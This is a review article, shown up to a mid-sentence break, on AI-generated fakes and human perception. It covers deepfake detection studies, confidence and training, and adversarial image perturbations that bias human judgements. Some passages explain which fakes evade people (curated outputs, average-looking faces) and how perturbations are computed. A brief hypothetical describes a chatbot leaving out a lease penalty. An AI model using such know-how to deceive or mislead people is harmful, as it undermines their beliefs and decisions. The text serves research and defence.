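# AI that deceives, distorts or suppresses human perception, and the limits of detecting and resisting it

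## What counts as deceiving, distorting or suppressing perception, and how is detection measured?

Artificial intelligence (AI) software can produce voices, pictures and video that pass for recordings, alter recordings of real events, and answer questions in ordinary language. Each of these abilities can leave people with false beliefs. Researchers in psychology and computer science study whether people notice when this happens, whether software can detect it for them, and whether noticing helps them. The two fields use different terms, so this section defines the main ones using a few ordinary cases.

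A woman answers the phone and thinks she hears her son asking for money, but the voice is a computer-made copy. A man looks at an office party photo in which somebody has erased a colleague and filled the gap with wall. A tenant asks a chatbot whether she can leave her lease early. It correctly explains the notice period but doesn't mention the penalty clause, which will cost her two months' rent.

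The cloned voice is a *fabrication* because it presents something that did not happen or does not exist. Synthetic media are pictures, audio, video or text that an AI model has produced or substantially altered, and a deepfake is synthetic media that passes for a real person or event. The erased colleague and the missing clause are examples of *suppression*, which means keeping a person from perceiving or learning something that is there, by removing it, covering it, drawing attention away from it or leaving it out. If the editor had kept the colleague in the picture but darkened her face until she looked ill-tempered, that would have been *distortion*, which means changing how people perceive a real thing without replacing it.

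*Manipulation* is influence that works by hiding its aim or method, or by exploiting a weakness in judgement. The caller manipulates the mother when he insists that the money must arrive within the hour, because panic leaves her no time to think. The chatbot's answer would be manipulation if the landlord had set it up to omit penalties. It would still be suppression if the software never had the lease, because fabrication, distortion and suppression are defined by their effect, whatever anyone intended.

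The categories overlap at the edges (erasing the colleague meant inventing some wall), and older attempts to sort deceptions had the same problem. *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), a National Academies review of research on human performance, defines deception as manipulating appearances to convey a false reality. This includes both simulation, which is giving out wrong information, and dissimulation, which is hiding or withholding information, and it need not involve an explicit lie. The reviewers found it hard to name other features that all deceptions share, and settled for a family resemblance.

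### Where the interference acts

A person forms a belief about an event in several steps. A signal, in the form of light or sound, reaches the eyes or ears, and attention selects part of it. The person forms a percept (the thing as seen or heard) from that part, then uses judgement to draw conclusions from the percept. The person remembers some of all this and relies on those memories in later judgements.

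*A psychologically-based taxonomy of misdirection* (Kuhn, Caffaratti and colleagues, 2014) sorts stage magicians' methods by the mental process each one disrupts. A spectator perceives the trick, remembers parts of it, and may then reason about how it worked. Magicians have long experience of interfering with each of these processes, which also affect one another because memories guide both reasoning and attention.

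Fabrication acts on the signal. The mother's hearing, attention and memory all work properly on a false input. Erasing and covering also act on the signal, as when a magician turns sideways so that his body hides the hand going into his pocket. Distraction acts on attention and leaves the signal unchanged. Kuhn and colleagues recount how the magician Blackstone had a technician chase a duck that had escaped from a box while someone else removed the remaining ducks in full view of the audience, which was watching the chase. Distortion may start with an altered signal, but its effect is in the percept, as when an optical illusion makes people see a grouping of objects that does not exist.

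Manipulation often acts on judgement, and a person may be manipulated while perceiving everything accurately. In the egg bag trick, the magician pretends to sneak an egg under his arm and then shows the audience a bag that looks empty. The audience thinks the egg is under his arm, so it pays little attention to the bag, which has a secret compartment. Interference can also alter memory after the event, because people rebuild their memories from fragments and can remember things that never happened.

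The stage at which a deception acts affects how well people can resist it. People can often overcome a distraction by deciding to watch something else, but Kuhn and colleagues point out that masking and camouflage are harder for spectators to overcome by intention. Looking carefully won't reveal an object hidden by a jacket or the colleague removed from the party picture.

Suppression, unlike the other kinds of interference, leaves nothing to inspect. The mother can listen to the voice for an odd pause or ask a question that only her son could answer. The tenant has only a set of true sentences, and to find the fault she would already have to know that leases can carry penalty clauses. The party picture is a less pure case, since the file contains a patch of invented wall that an expert might examine, but an ordinary viewer has no reason to do so. The magician Arturo de Ascanio wanted secrets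 to be "not shown, not known to exist, not even suspected", and omission easily meets that standard. Exposing an omission usually requires comparing the item with something outside it, such as another guest's photographs or the lease itself.

*Detection* is recognising that something is false or steered, and *resistance* is not being influenced by it. Either can occur without the other. A shopper may see that the countdown clock on a website is a sales trick and still buy in a hurry. A mother who always rings her son back on his usual number before sending money is protected even when a fake of his voice convinces her completely. Researchers measure detection by asking people which items are fake, but to measure resistance they have to compare the choices or beliefs of people who met the influence with those of similar people who did not.

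### Measuring detection

Suppose an observer looks at 100 fake pictures and 100 real ones and judges whether each is fake. She calls 60 of the fakes fake, so her *hit rate* is 60%. She also calls 30 of the real pictures fake, so her *false-alarm rate* is 30%. She is right about 60 fakes and 70 real pictures, or 130 of the 200, so her accuracy is 65%. When a test has equal numbers of fake and real pictures, accuracy is one half plus half the difference between the two rates, here 0.5 + (0.60 − 0.30)/2, according to a University of Birmingham handout.

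That 65% blends her ability to tell fakes from real pictures with her readiness to say "fake". Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that every picture gives the observer some amount of evidence of fakery. Fakes give more on average, but the ranges for fakes and real pictures overlap. She says "fake" whenever the evidence passes a level she has set, called the criterion. Lowering the criterion increases both hits and false alarms. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe radiologists in the 1940s who classified the same X-rays differently, partly because they had different criteria for calling an image abnormal.

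*Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", measures the ability on its own:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Fifty per cent is at zero, 60% at 0.253 and 30% at −0.524. The observer's d′ is therefore 0.253 + 0.524, or about 0.78. The average fake gives her about three quarters of a standard deviation more evidence than the average real picture. A d′ of zero means she cannot tell fakes from real pictures. In Stanislaw and Todorov's illustration, a d′ of 2 corresponds to a hit rate of 93% with a false-alarm rate of 31%.

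A more cautious observer might call only 40% of the fakes fake but raise a false alarm on only 10% of the real pictures. His accuracy is also 65%, but his d′ is about 1.03, so by this measure he discriminates better than she does. But as Stanislaw and Todorov explain, d′ is independent of the criterion only if the evidence from fakes and from real items follows bell curves of equal width, and a plain yes-or-no test cannot show whether it does.

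Accuracy can mislead even more when fakes are rare. An observer who calls every picture real without looking gets all 100 real pictures right and scores 50% on the even mix. If only two pictures in every hundred are fake, the same observer scores 98%, while the woman with the 60% hit rate scores about 70%. The share of fakes, called the *base rate*, affects how far a detector's verdicts can be trusted in use, as well as what an accuracy figure means in a test.

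The chance level for an observer's hit rate in spotting fakes is their own false-alarm rate. Someone who can't tell fakes from real pictures and calls one picture in ten fake at random will catch about one fake in ten. Chance is 50% only for someone who calls half the pictures fake. A cautious observer who catches 40% of fakes with 10% false alarms is therefore well above chance, although 40% is less than half. WISE's *Signal Detection*, an online statistics tutorial, applies the same reasoning to a man whose deafness is in doubt. He reports a tone on half the trials that contain none, so if he were deaf and guessing, he should also report about half of the real tones. He reports only 10% of them, which is so far below chance that he must be hearing them.

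A better measure for software is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or *AUROC*. A *detector* is a program that classifies an item as real or synthetic from the item itself. It normally outputs a score, and its user chooses the threshold for calling an item fake. The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random fake gets a more suspicious score than a random real item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

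Under the bell-curve assumption, either measure can be calculated from the other using AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. A d′ of 0.78 gives an AUROC of about 0.71, so the first observer, who is right 65% of the time when she judges pictures singly, should pick the fake out of a pair about 71% of the time. Equally skilled people will therefore score higher in a study that shows pairs than in one that shows single items.

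### Missing what is in plain view

All these measures depend on the observer knowing that there is something to look for, but suppression usually works on people who don't know. Psychologists had studied such failures to notice, under two names, long before synthetic media existed.

*Inattentional blindness* is the failure to notice something plainly visible but unexpected while paying attention to something else. Simons and Chabris (1999), in *Gorillas in our midst*, showed people a 75-second video of two teams, one in white shirts and one in black, each passing a basketball. The viewers silently counted one team's passes. After about 45 seconds, a woman with an open umbrella or a woman in a gorilla suit walked through the players for five seconds. Of the 192 viewers in the analysis, 46% did not report her. Half of the videos were made by superimposing semi-transparent films, which made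 the task harder, but a third of viewers missed her in ordinary footage too.

Viewers following the black team noticed the black gorilla far more often (58%) than those following the white team (27%). A harder counting task cut the noticing rate from 64% to 45%. In an extra version, the gorilla stopped, faced the camera and thumped its chest, and six of twelve new viewers still missed it.

Professional experience does not stop people from missing unexpected events. In *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, a study of security-camera monitoring, 66% of 171 participants failed to report an unexpected event. Among experienced operators, 61% failed to report it when it was relevant to their task and 76% when it was not. Knowing about the gorilla does not help much either. *But Did You See the Gorilla?* describes a sequel Simons made in 2010, in which viewers watched so intently for the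 gorilla that they overlooked other unexpected events.

Researchers dispute how much of this is really blindness. The classic experiments ask people whether they noticed anything, and someone who is unsure may say no. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, tested this on 25,000 people. They needed so many because each person can supply only one useful trial before learning to expect a surprise. In one experiment, an unexpected red line appeared beside the main task, and 28.6% of participants denied noticing anything unusual. When asked to guess which side the line had been on, 63.6% of those participants chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected by chance. To measure the false-alarm rate, the experimenters also questioned people who had been shown no extra object. They found a general bias towards answering "no".

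So some people who "miss" something have registered a trace of it. Nartker and colleagues could show this only for the group as a whole, and a trace that shows up under direct questioning would not have helped anyone who had no reason to ask. Still, the raw percentage of people counted as not noticing probably overstates how many saw nothing.

*Change blindness* is the failure to notice that something has changed from one view to the next. In an experiment that Simons and Chabris recount, people were giving directions to a stranger when two others carried a door between them. A different person replaced the stranger while the door blocked the view, and many of those giving directions continued without noticing.

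Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, studied the effect under controlled conditions. They alternated a photograph with an altered copy in which an object had vanished, moved or changed colour. Each image appeared for 240 milliseconds, followed by an 80-millisecond blank. Observers knew that something would change and kept looking until they found it. They took 4.7 seconds on average to find changes to things that people tend to mention when describing the scene. Changes to things nobody mentions, such as a railing in the background, took 10.9 seconds on average, and some took more than 50.

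Without the blanks, observers took an average of 0.9 seconds to notice the change. An abrupt change normally produces a flash of local motion that draws attention to the spot, but the blank masks that motion by making the whole picture flicker. Any interruption of the view might hide a change in the same way, including one that a headset creates while it redraws its wearer's surroundings. When Rensink and colleagues gave observers a word naming the part that would change, the observers found the change much faster. Background details took hardly longer than central ones, so the flicker had not made the objects hard to see.

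## Can people tell generated pictures, voices and videos from real ones?

When researchers tell people that some items in a test are fake and ask them to pick those out, people do slightly better than a coin toss on average. But scores vary a lot between tests. In recent experiments with pictures, untrained people were right from 51% to 89% of the time. Much of this variation seems to depend on which software made the fakes and whether somebody had chosen the most convincing ones.

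### Averages across many studies

The broadest figure comes from a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, which also circulated as *As good as chance*, collected experiments on how well people detect high-quality deepfakes. They took 137 results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Some of these results were accuracy figures, while others were values of d′ or odds ratios, so the researchers pooled each measure separately. The accuracy figures were:

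| Medium | Results pooled | Accuracy | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 8 | 62.1% | 38.2–83.2% |
| Video | 26 | 57.3% | 47.8–66.6% |
| Pictures | 18 | 53.2% | 42.1–64.6% |
| Text | 15 | 52.0% | 37.4–65.9% |
| All media | 67 | 55.5% | 48.9–62.1% |

A confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. All five intervals include 50%, so Diel and colleagues describe human performance as at chance level. Strictly, this means the pooled data cannot rule out guessing. The audio interval is so wide that it rules out very little.

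The meta-analysis concludes from its odds ratios that people do worse than chance at detecting deepfakes. The pooled value was 0.64, which corresponds to a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake (0.64 divided by 1.64). But detecting 39% of deepfakes is worse than chance only if people call more than 39% of real items fake. If the 39% and the 55.5% accuracy described the same test, with equal numbers of real and fake items, people would have called about 28% of the real items fake. That would mean they had some ability to tell the two apart but were reluctant to say "fake".

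Most of the fakes used in these experiments are now old. Diel and colleagues last searched for studies in October 2024, and the experiments they found used fakes made even earlier. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) found only nine earlier studies that gave accuracy figures for photorealistic fake faces. Most such studies have relied on StyleGAN2, a face generator published in 2020.

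A newer meta-analysis, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), covers only still pictures of faces. It pooled 51 experiments with 13,197 people who knew they were looking for fakes. Their average accuracy was 56.1%, almost the same as in the older analysis, but this time the researchers could conclude that people do better than guessing. Participants were more accurate on real faces than on fake ones, which again suggests a tendency to answer "real".

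Stockner and colleagues found large differences between studies, related to factors including the year of publication and the type of deepfake. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025) reviewed 40 studies in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* and also found that accuracy varied widely. An average over such different tests is a poor guide to how well someone would detect a particular fake, so the individual experiments are more informative.

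### Newer pictures can be easier to spot

Guo and colleagues tested whether pictures from newer generators are harder to detect than those from older ones. Each of the 524 adults in the study saw pictures from one of five generators. The researchers explained the study's purpose beforehand, so everyone knew that fakes were present. In one task, participants judged whether each of ten pictures, shown one at a time, was real.

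Before any training, they were right about 57% of the time with StyleGAN2, 65% with its 2021 successor, StyleGAN3, and 72% with GRAM-HD, a face generator from 2023. They were right 89% of the time with Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 2024, and 78% with the picture generator available through GPT-5 in ChatGPT in 2025. These last two systems can draw almost anything from a written description, whereas the other three specialise in faces.

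The researchers inspected 100 faces from each generator for signs that they were fake. More than half of the faces from Stable Diffusion and GPT-5 looked too perfect and idealised, which viewers can notice at a glance. None of the StyleGAN faces looked that way, but they had flaws in the details, such as mismatched earrings or hair that merged with the skin. StyleGAN3 also left tiny oval and diamond patterns in the skin, which are hard to see without magnification.

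Homeland Security Newswire's *People Are Overconfident About Spotting AI Faces* lists distorted teeth, glasses that merged into faces and ears that did not attach properly among the signs that used to identify generated faces. Guo and colleagues found no faulty teeth, ears or glasses in their sample of GPT-5 faces, so the older advice to check for such errors would not have helped people identify them, although the overall look of the pictures might have.

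In a larger experiment, reported in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) asked 1,664 people to label 20 portraits each as real or AI-generated. The fakes came from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Average accuracy was also high, at 85.2%. Phone users who said they relied on skin or surface texture, a painting-like appearance or intuition scored somewhat higher than those who did not. Accuracy fell with age, by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age among phone users and 0.2 among people on computers.

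The 85% is less impressive than it looks, because two thirds of the pictures in the pool were fake. If the tests had the same mix, a person who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67%. In both this study and the one by Guo and colleagues, the real photographs came from a collection of portraits posted on the photo-sharing site Flickr. Polished fakes may stand out more among these portraits than among professional headshots.

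Generated pictures are much harder to identify when somebody has selected the most realistic ones. For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) gave the image generator Midjourney v7 captions from real photographs, ran each caption several times and kept the most realistic results. His 165 participants, who knew they had to find the fakes, averaged 54% correct. The share of correct answers ranged from 26% for the hardest picture to 87% for the easiest. Pavão argues that people who share generated pictures online also choose their best ones. A fraudster who needs a single profile photograph can discard any number of failures, so a generator's best pictures matter more than its average ones.

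### Faces that are too average

In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues tested whether super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, are also better at spotting generated ones. They compared 36 super-recognisers with 89 motivated volunteers, who were also better than average at recognising faces. Each person saw 200 faces, half of them real, and had to say which were computer-generated (Dolan, 2026, *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*). The researchers had removed pictures with obvious flaws (UNSW, 2026, *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*).

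The volunteers were right 50.7% of the time and the super-recognisers 57.3%, though the two groups' scores overlapped a lot. Combining the answers of eight super-recognisers improved accuracy significantly, but combining the volunteers' answers had no effect. Pooling answers helps when people make different mistakes and have some real information, and the volunteers seem to have had almost no such information.

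The super-recognisers picked up on how typical the faces were. Dunn and colleagues used neural networks trained on face recognition to place each picture in a "face-space", a kind of map with the most typical faces at its centre. The generated faces, which tended to be symmetrical and well proportioned, were closer to the centre than the real ones. Super-recognisers were more likely to call a face fake the closer it was to the centre, but the volunteers showed no such pattern. They relied on age instead, often assuming that older-looking faces were real.

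Scientific American also describes generated faces as drifting toward statistical averages. One likely reason is that unusual features are rare in the training photographs. The training method may add to the effect. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* explains that generators such as StyleGAN consist of two networks. One makes faces, the other classifies faces as real or generated, and the first improves by making faces that the second classifies as real. Faces with ordinary features are probably more likely to pass than faces with odd ones.

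Average faces also feel familiar, which can lead people to take them for real. In some experiments, people judged generated faces to be real more often than photographs of actual people, an effect psychologists call AI hyperrealism. The University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces* describes a test using StyleGAN3 faces. Participants knew that some of the faces were generated, but untrained people with typical abilities identified only 31% of the fakes, and super-recognisers 41%.

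This may not be true of every generator. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* used faces from a diffusion model, which makes a picture by gradually removing noise. Participants judged the real faces to be real more often than they did the generated ones, and rated the real faces as less distinctive. The researchers suggest that diffusion models may produce more varied faces. They also point out that they used faces from several ethnic groups, while the best-known hyperrealism study and the super-recogniser experiment used only white faces.

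### Voices and videos

There is much less evidence on voices. Only eight of the 67 accuracy results that Diel and colleagues pooled were for audio. The study of diffusion faces also tested voices and concluded that detecting generated faces and detecting generated voices are not a single general skill, so results for faces cannot show how well people detect generated voices.

Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *What I See is What I Hear*, tested 80 people with different levels of hearing. Each person watched 30 short clips of American politicians and newscasters, half of them genuine. Participants knew that some clips were fake and could replay them. In two of the fakes, the researchers had changed only the voice. The 31 participants with normal hearing caught 90% of these voice-only fakes.

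The researchers made the fake voices in two ways. Text-to-speech software reads a script in a copied voice, while voice conversion makes a recording of one person sound like another. Hearing participants caught 92% of the fakes with text-to-speech and 84% of those with converted voices, counting clips in which the pictures were also altered. Conversion keeps the timing of the original speech, which may be why it is more convincing.

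These results should not reassure anyone who gets a suspicious phone call. The 90% figure rests on 62 judgments, two voice-only fakes per person. The researchers used freely available voice software from early 2025. Participants could also compare the voice with the speaker's face, while a mother who hears her son's cloned voice on the phone has no face to look at and usually no recording to replay.

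The other groups' results depended on how much they could hear. The 15 hard-of-hearing participants caught 90% of the voice-only fakes, and the 17 who used cochlear implants (devices that stimulate the hearing nerve electrically) caught 79%. The 17 deaf participants caught 41%, but they also called a third of the genuine clips fake. The difference between those two rates was not statistically significant, so they may have been unable to detect the voice-only fakes at all. When the researchers also altered the picture, deaf participants caught 85%, about as many as everyone else.

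Across all the clips, people with hearing loss were less accurate mainly because they called 30% of the genuine ones fake, compared with 11% for people with normal hearing. Pasternak and colleagues did not provide captions, but they note that captions can convey a speaker's words without the sounds that might expose a fake.

In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh (2026) showed each of 195 young adults four videos of public figures, two of them deepfakes, and asked which were real. Participants correctly identified 79% of the real videos and 72% of the deepfakes. Those who said they looked at the speaker's appearance identified 84% of the deepfakes, compared with 48% for those who said they went by production quality.

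Listening to the tone of voice was associated with 81% accuracy on real clips but only 69% on fakes, perhaps because a good copy of a voice makes the rest of the clip more believable. Combining visual and audio cues with background knowledge seemed to help people recognise real clips but did not significantly improve their detection of fakes. These are all correlations, so people who chose the better cues may simply have been better judges.

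### Confidence and accuracy

People's confidence doesn't always fall when they are wrong, so doubt may not protect those who can't detect fakes. In the super-recogniser study, confidence in an answer was related to whether it was correct for the super-recognisers but not for the volunteers. Chen and Goh's participants were less accurate on fake clips than on real ones, but equally confident about both (3.56 for fake and 3.57 for real on a five-point scale).

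Other studies found a closer match between confidence and accuracy. People in Kim and Kim's experiment who rated themselves as good at detecting AI pictures tended to score higher, and the hearing participants in the study by Pasternak and colleagues had a fairly accurate sense of how often they were right. But most people did well on those tests. People who are guessing can't tell which of their guesses are right, so confidence is probably least useful with the most convincing fakes. When deaf participants felt sure about a voice-only fake, they were wrong 68% of the time.

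Experience with ordinary AI tools can make this worse. The psychologist Amy Dawel of the Australian National University, who worked on the super-recogniser study, told Homeland Security Newswire that many people base their confidence on pictures from ChatGPT or DALL·E, which are less realistic than those from the most advanced face generators. The most advanced generators are not necessarily the newest, since StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 were the hardest to detect of the five that Guo and colleagues tested.

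### Whether training helps

Both meta-analyses give some support to the idea that people can learn to detect fakes. Diel and colleagues found an accuracy of 65.1% in experiments that gave people some form of help, although this included software and deliberately exaggerated fakes as well as training. Stockner and colleagues found 62.2% in experiments that aimed to improve detection.

Guo and colleagues compared two kinds of training. Some participants watched a five-minute video about flaws found across all five generators and then answered ten practice questions. Others watched a shorter video about the one generator they would be tested on and then answered five. The table shows average accuracy on single pictures before and after training.

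| Generator | General training | Training on that generator |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD | 72.8% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% |

General training barely helped people tell GPT-5 pictures from real photographs, and it made them worse at the same task with Stable Diffusion pictures. In both cases, they became more likely to call real photographs fake. Specific training worked better, especially for the two newest generators, and did not significantly increase false alarms. When 342 of the participants returned five months later, their accuracy had not fallen significantly, and they did about as well on new pictures from the same generator.

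But in daily life, nobody tells viewers which generator made a suspicious picture, so if each generator requires different training, they won't know what to look for. The general course is closer to what a school or an employer could offer, but its results were mixed even though it covered every generator in the test.

In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) trained 45 people to pay attention to general impressions of a face instead of looking for flaws. ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* lists the six qualities involved: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. All the participants got better at picking out fakes among faces they had not seen in training. Average accuracy nearly doubled, and the best performers made almost no mistakes. Participants'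 confidence began to match their accuracy only after training.

Accuracy can nearly double only if it starts at about 50% or lower. Dawel says that untrained people often take symmetry and attractiveness as signs that a face is human. The gains may have been so large because people were already noticing the right qualities but drawing the wrong conclusion, so they mainly had to reverse a rule, which is much easier than learning to see something new. A second group that took the test twice without training showed that practice alone did not explain the gains. A Canadian team repeated the result online.

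All of this work used StyleGAN faces, and Dawel says her team still has to find out whether the training works for other generators. There is some reason to doubt it, because in the experiment with diffusion faces, participants rated the real faces as less distinctive than the generated ones. Distinctiveness was still a useful clue there, but someone who had learned that distinctive faces are probably human would draw the wrong conclusion from it.

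Simple feedback helps much less. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, asked 110 people to judge 40 videos as real or fake and told them the correct answer after each one. The participants then judged the same videos again in a different order. Their accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0%. With a second set of videos, it rose from 59.5% to 68.2%.

Participants had already seen every answer, so they could have scored 100% the second time from memory alone. They still got about a third wrong, including 18% of those they had judged correctly the first time. They missed fewer fakes, but the share of real videos they called fake did not change significantly. Their confidence, which they rated afterwards, was about 12 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Because they saw no new videos, the experiment cannot show whether they had learned anything about deepfakes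 in general, let alone about fakes from an unfamiliar generator.

### When nobody gives a warning

Almost all these participants knew they were looking for fakes. People reading the news or answering the phone usually aren't looking for fakes, and they are thinking about something else. The gorilla experiments showed how easily people miss things in plain view when their attention is elsewhere. People outside experiments also spend less time looking. Pavão's participants took 7.3 seconds per picture on average. Quick answers were close to random, and participants who looked longer did better. He expects people scrolling through social media to do worse than his participants.

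In daily life, people have information that experiments leave out. A friend may know that a man in a video was somewhere else that day, or that he would never talk that way. Such knowledge helps mostly with familiar people, and not at all with a stranger's profile picture.

KUER's *Think you can spot a deepfake?* reports on a Utah Valley University survey in which researchers gave more than 600 people a mix of real and fake material, some of it about politics. Only 16% could tell a real video from an imitation, and the rest were wrong or unsure. The researchers said this was significantly fewer than in their study two years earlier, but KUER gives no figure for that study. It also does not say whether the participants knew that some of the material was fake. The 16% is not comparable with the accuracy figures above, because people could say they were unsure.

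The survey also measured changes in opinion and found no statistically significant difference between people who saw a real video and those who saw a synthetic one. A survey of this size could miss a small difference, but the result is what one would expect if most viewers took the fake for real. Students had made the fakes in a few days with publicly available tools.

Constant suspicion would not solve the problem, because most of what people see is real. The hearing participants in the study by Pasternak and colleagues caught 87% of fakes and wrongly rejected 11% of genuine clips. If someone that accurate watched 1,000 clips, 20 of them fake, they would catch about 17 of the fakes but also reject about 110 genuine clips. Only about one in seven of the clips they rejected would be fake.

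## Can an image be altered so that people see it differently without noticing the change?

Most of the fakes in those experiments were pictures and recordings of things that never happened. Somebody can also distort a real photograph by changing its pixels slightly. Very faint changes can bias people's guesses about a picture by a few percentage points, and larger ones can make most people name a different animal. But none of the main experiments has shown a single change that both escapes notice and makes people see something else.

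### How software computes the change

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the numbers in a picture and gives a probability for each of a fixed set of categories. A colour picture has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255, so a picture of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. Raising one of them by 1 shifts the probabilities very slightly, and the network's equations give the direction and size of that shift for every number at once. This list of shifts is called the gradient.

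Suppose someone wants the network to classify a photograph of an omelette as a cat. Software computes the gradient of the cat probability and moves every number a little in the direction that increases it. It then recalculates the gradient for the altered picture and takes another step, trimming any change that exceeds a cap, ε. Written out, it searches for the altered picture X′ that makes

−log P(cat | X′) as small as possible, while |X′ᵢ − Xᵢ| ≤ ε for every number i

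With a cap of 2, a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 118 to 122. Each change has little effect, but nearly 200,000 of them push the picture's classification towards the same chosen category. Together, these small computed changes are called an *adversarial perturbation*. To a person, it usually looks like faint noise, if it is visible at all.

For years, researchers assumed that such perturbations affected only machines. In one example, a network classified a panda as a gibbon after a change of less than one level, which is too small to store in an ordinary image file. The method also requires the network's internal numbers, and nobody has the equivalent for a brain. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) lists other reasons to doubt that people would be affected. The eye sees fine detail only near the centre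 of gaze, so it loses much of the perturbation, and the visual cortex has many feedback connections that these networks lack.

The assumption was still worth testing because perturbations computed for one network often fool others with a different design or different training pictures, especially when computed against several networks at once. If they can fool a network their makers couldn't access, they might also fool people.

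### A glimpse of a cat

Elsayed and colleagues computed changes to images that were designed to fool ten neural networks at once, each fitted with a filter that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does. They showed the altered images to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of flickering patterns to cut short further processing. The participants then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Each pixel value could change by at most 32 levels, which was enough for people to notice on the screen, though people with unlimited time generally still recognised the original animal.

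Any kind of noise might make a briefly glimpsed cat harder to recognise. To check for this, the researchers also flipped each perturbation upside down and added it to the same picture. The flipped version is exactly as strong but no longer lines up with the picture's edges and textures. It changed the answers of two test networks less than 1.5% of the time, while the upright perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.

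People also made more mistakes with the upright version. They were less accurate with the upright perturbation in 61 of 91 comparisons, a total that counts some participants more than once because they did more than one task (cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage). In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report an experiment with the same design and number of participants, and put the increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points.

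The flip is an imperfect control, because an upright perturbation may cover up the parts of the picture that people need. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rate was still 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones. The 2018 experiment dealt with this problem better by including trials in which neither answer was right. For example, people saw an aeroplane that the software had pushed towards "dog" and had to choose between cat and dog. They chose the intended animal more than half the time, and hiding parts of an aeroplane would not make it look more like a dog than a cat. This bias was statistically significant only for quicker answers.

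### Unlimited time to look

A picture of an omelette looks so much like an omelette that any faint hint of a cat is hard to measure. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore showed people two altered copies of the same picture, side by side for as long as they liked, and asked which was more like a cat. Both copies showed the same omelette, so the omelette gave people no reason to pick one over the other. The alterations changed each pixel by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels, and each version of the experiment had about 390 participants.

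When software altered one copy of a cat picture towards the category "cat" and another copy away from it, people favoured the first by 3 to 5 percentage points over chance. Sharpening a picture might have the same effect, so this result may have a simpler explanation. The bias was 5 to 7 points when the comparison picture carried a mirror image of the same perturbation, and also when the software altered the two pictures towards different categories, such as cat and truck. The last result is the most convincing because the researchers asked about both categories for the same pair and people's answers changed with the question, so they were not simply picking the cleaner-looking picture.

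These figures are averages over the four caps, and the bias grew as the cap rose. In the test with two different targets, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time at a cap of 2. For the overall average to reach 5 to 7 points, the bias at the three larger caps must have averaged roughly 6 to 9 points. A neural network that was not used to compute the perturbations made the predicted choice 85.3% of the time at a cap of 2.

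In a choice between two pictures, 52% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.07, a real but very small effect. The imaginary observer who caught 60% of fakes had a d′ of 0.78.

The effect is also a bias in people's guesses rather than a change in what they see. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily between two virtually identical pictures, neither of which looked anything like a cat. When participants had to classify single altered pictures, they made few errors even at a cap of 16. In daily life, people nearly always have a better basis for a judgement than such a faint alteration.

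Veerabadran and colleagues are still worried, because a weak effect on each viewer could add up across a large population and software can produce the pictures automatically. They tested only categories of objects and animals, though, and leave open whether a perturbation could change an impression such as how trustworthy someone looks.

### Networks that resist faint noise

Perturbations are much more powerful when computed with a network that has undergone adversarial training. Such a network is trained to give the right answer despite perturbations repeatedly computed to fool it. Faint noise then no longer fools it, and the changes that still do tend to mean something to people too, such as a hint of a beak or a shell.

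*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested such changes on 119 people. It limited the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1) rather than the change to each pixel value. Two ordinary photographs differ by about 130 on this measure, and the main results used a limit of 30. A change of 30 spread evenly over the picture alters each pixel value by about 20 levels out of 255.

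Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from nine kinds of animal. With a budget of 30, about 90% of their answers did not name the original animal. When the software altered a picture to look like a particular animal, people named that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. This targeting worked nearly as well on photographs from the internet and social media (55%). Letting people look for up to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

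Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect. Nor did blending in a photograph of the target animal at the same strength. So the effect depends on which network computes the change as well as on how large the change is:

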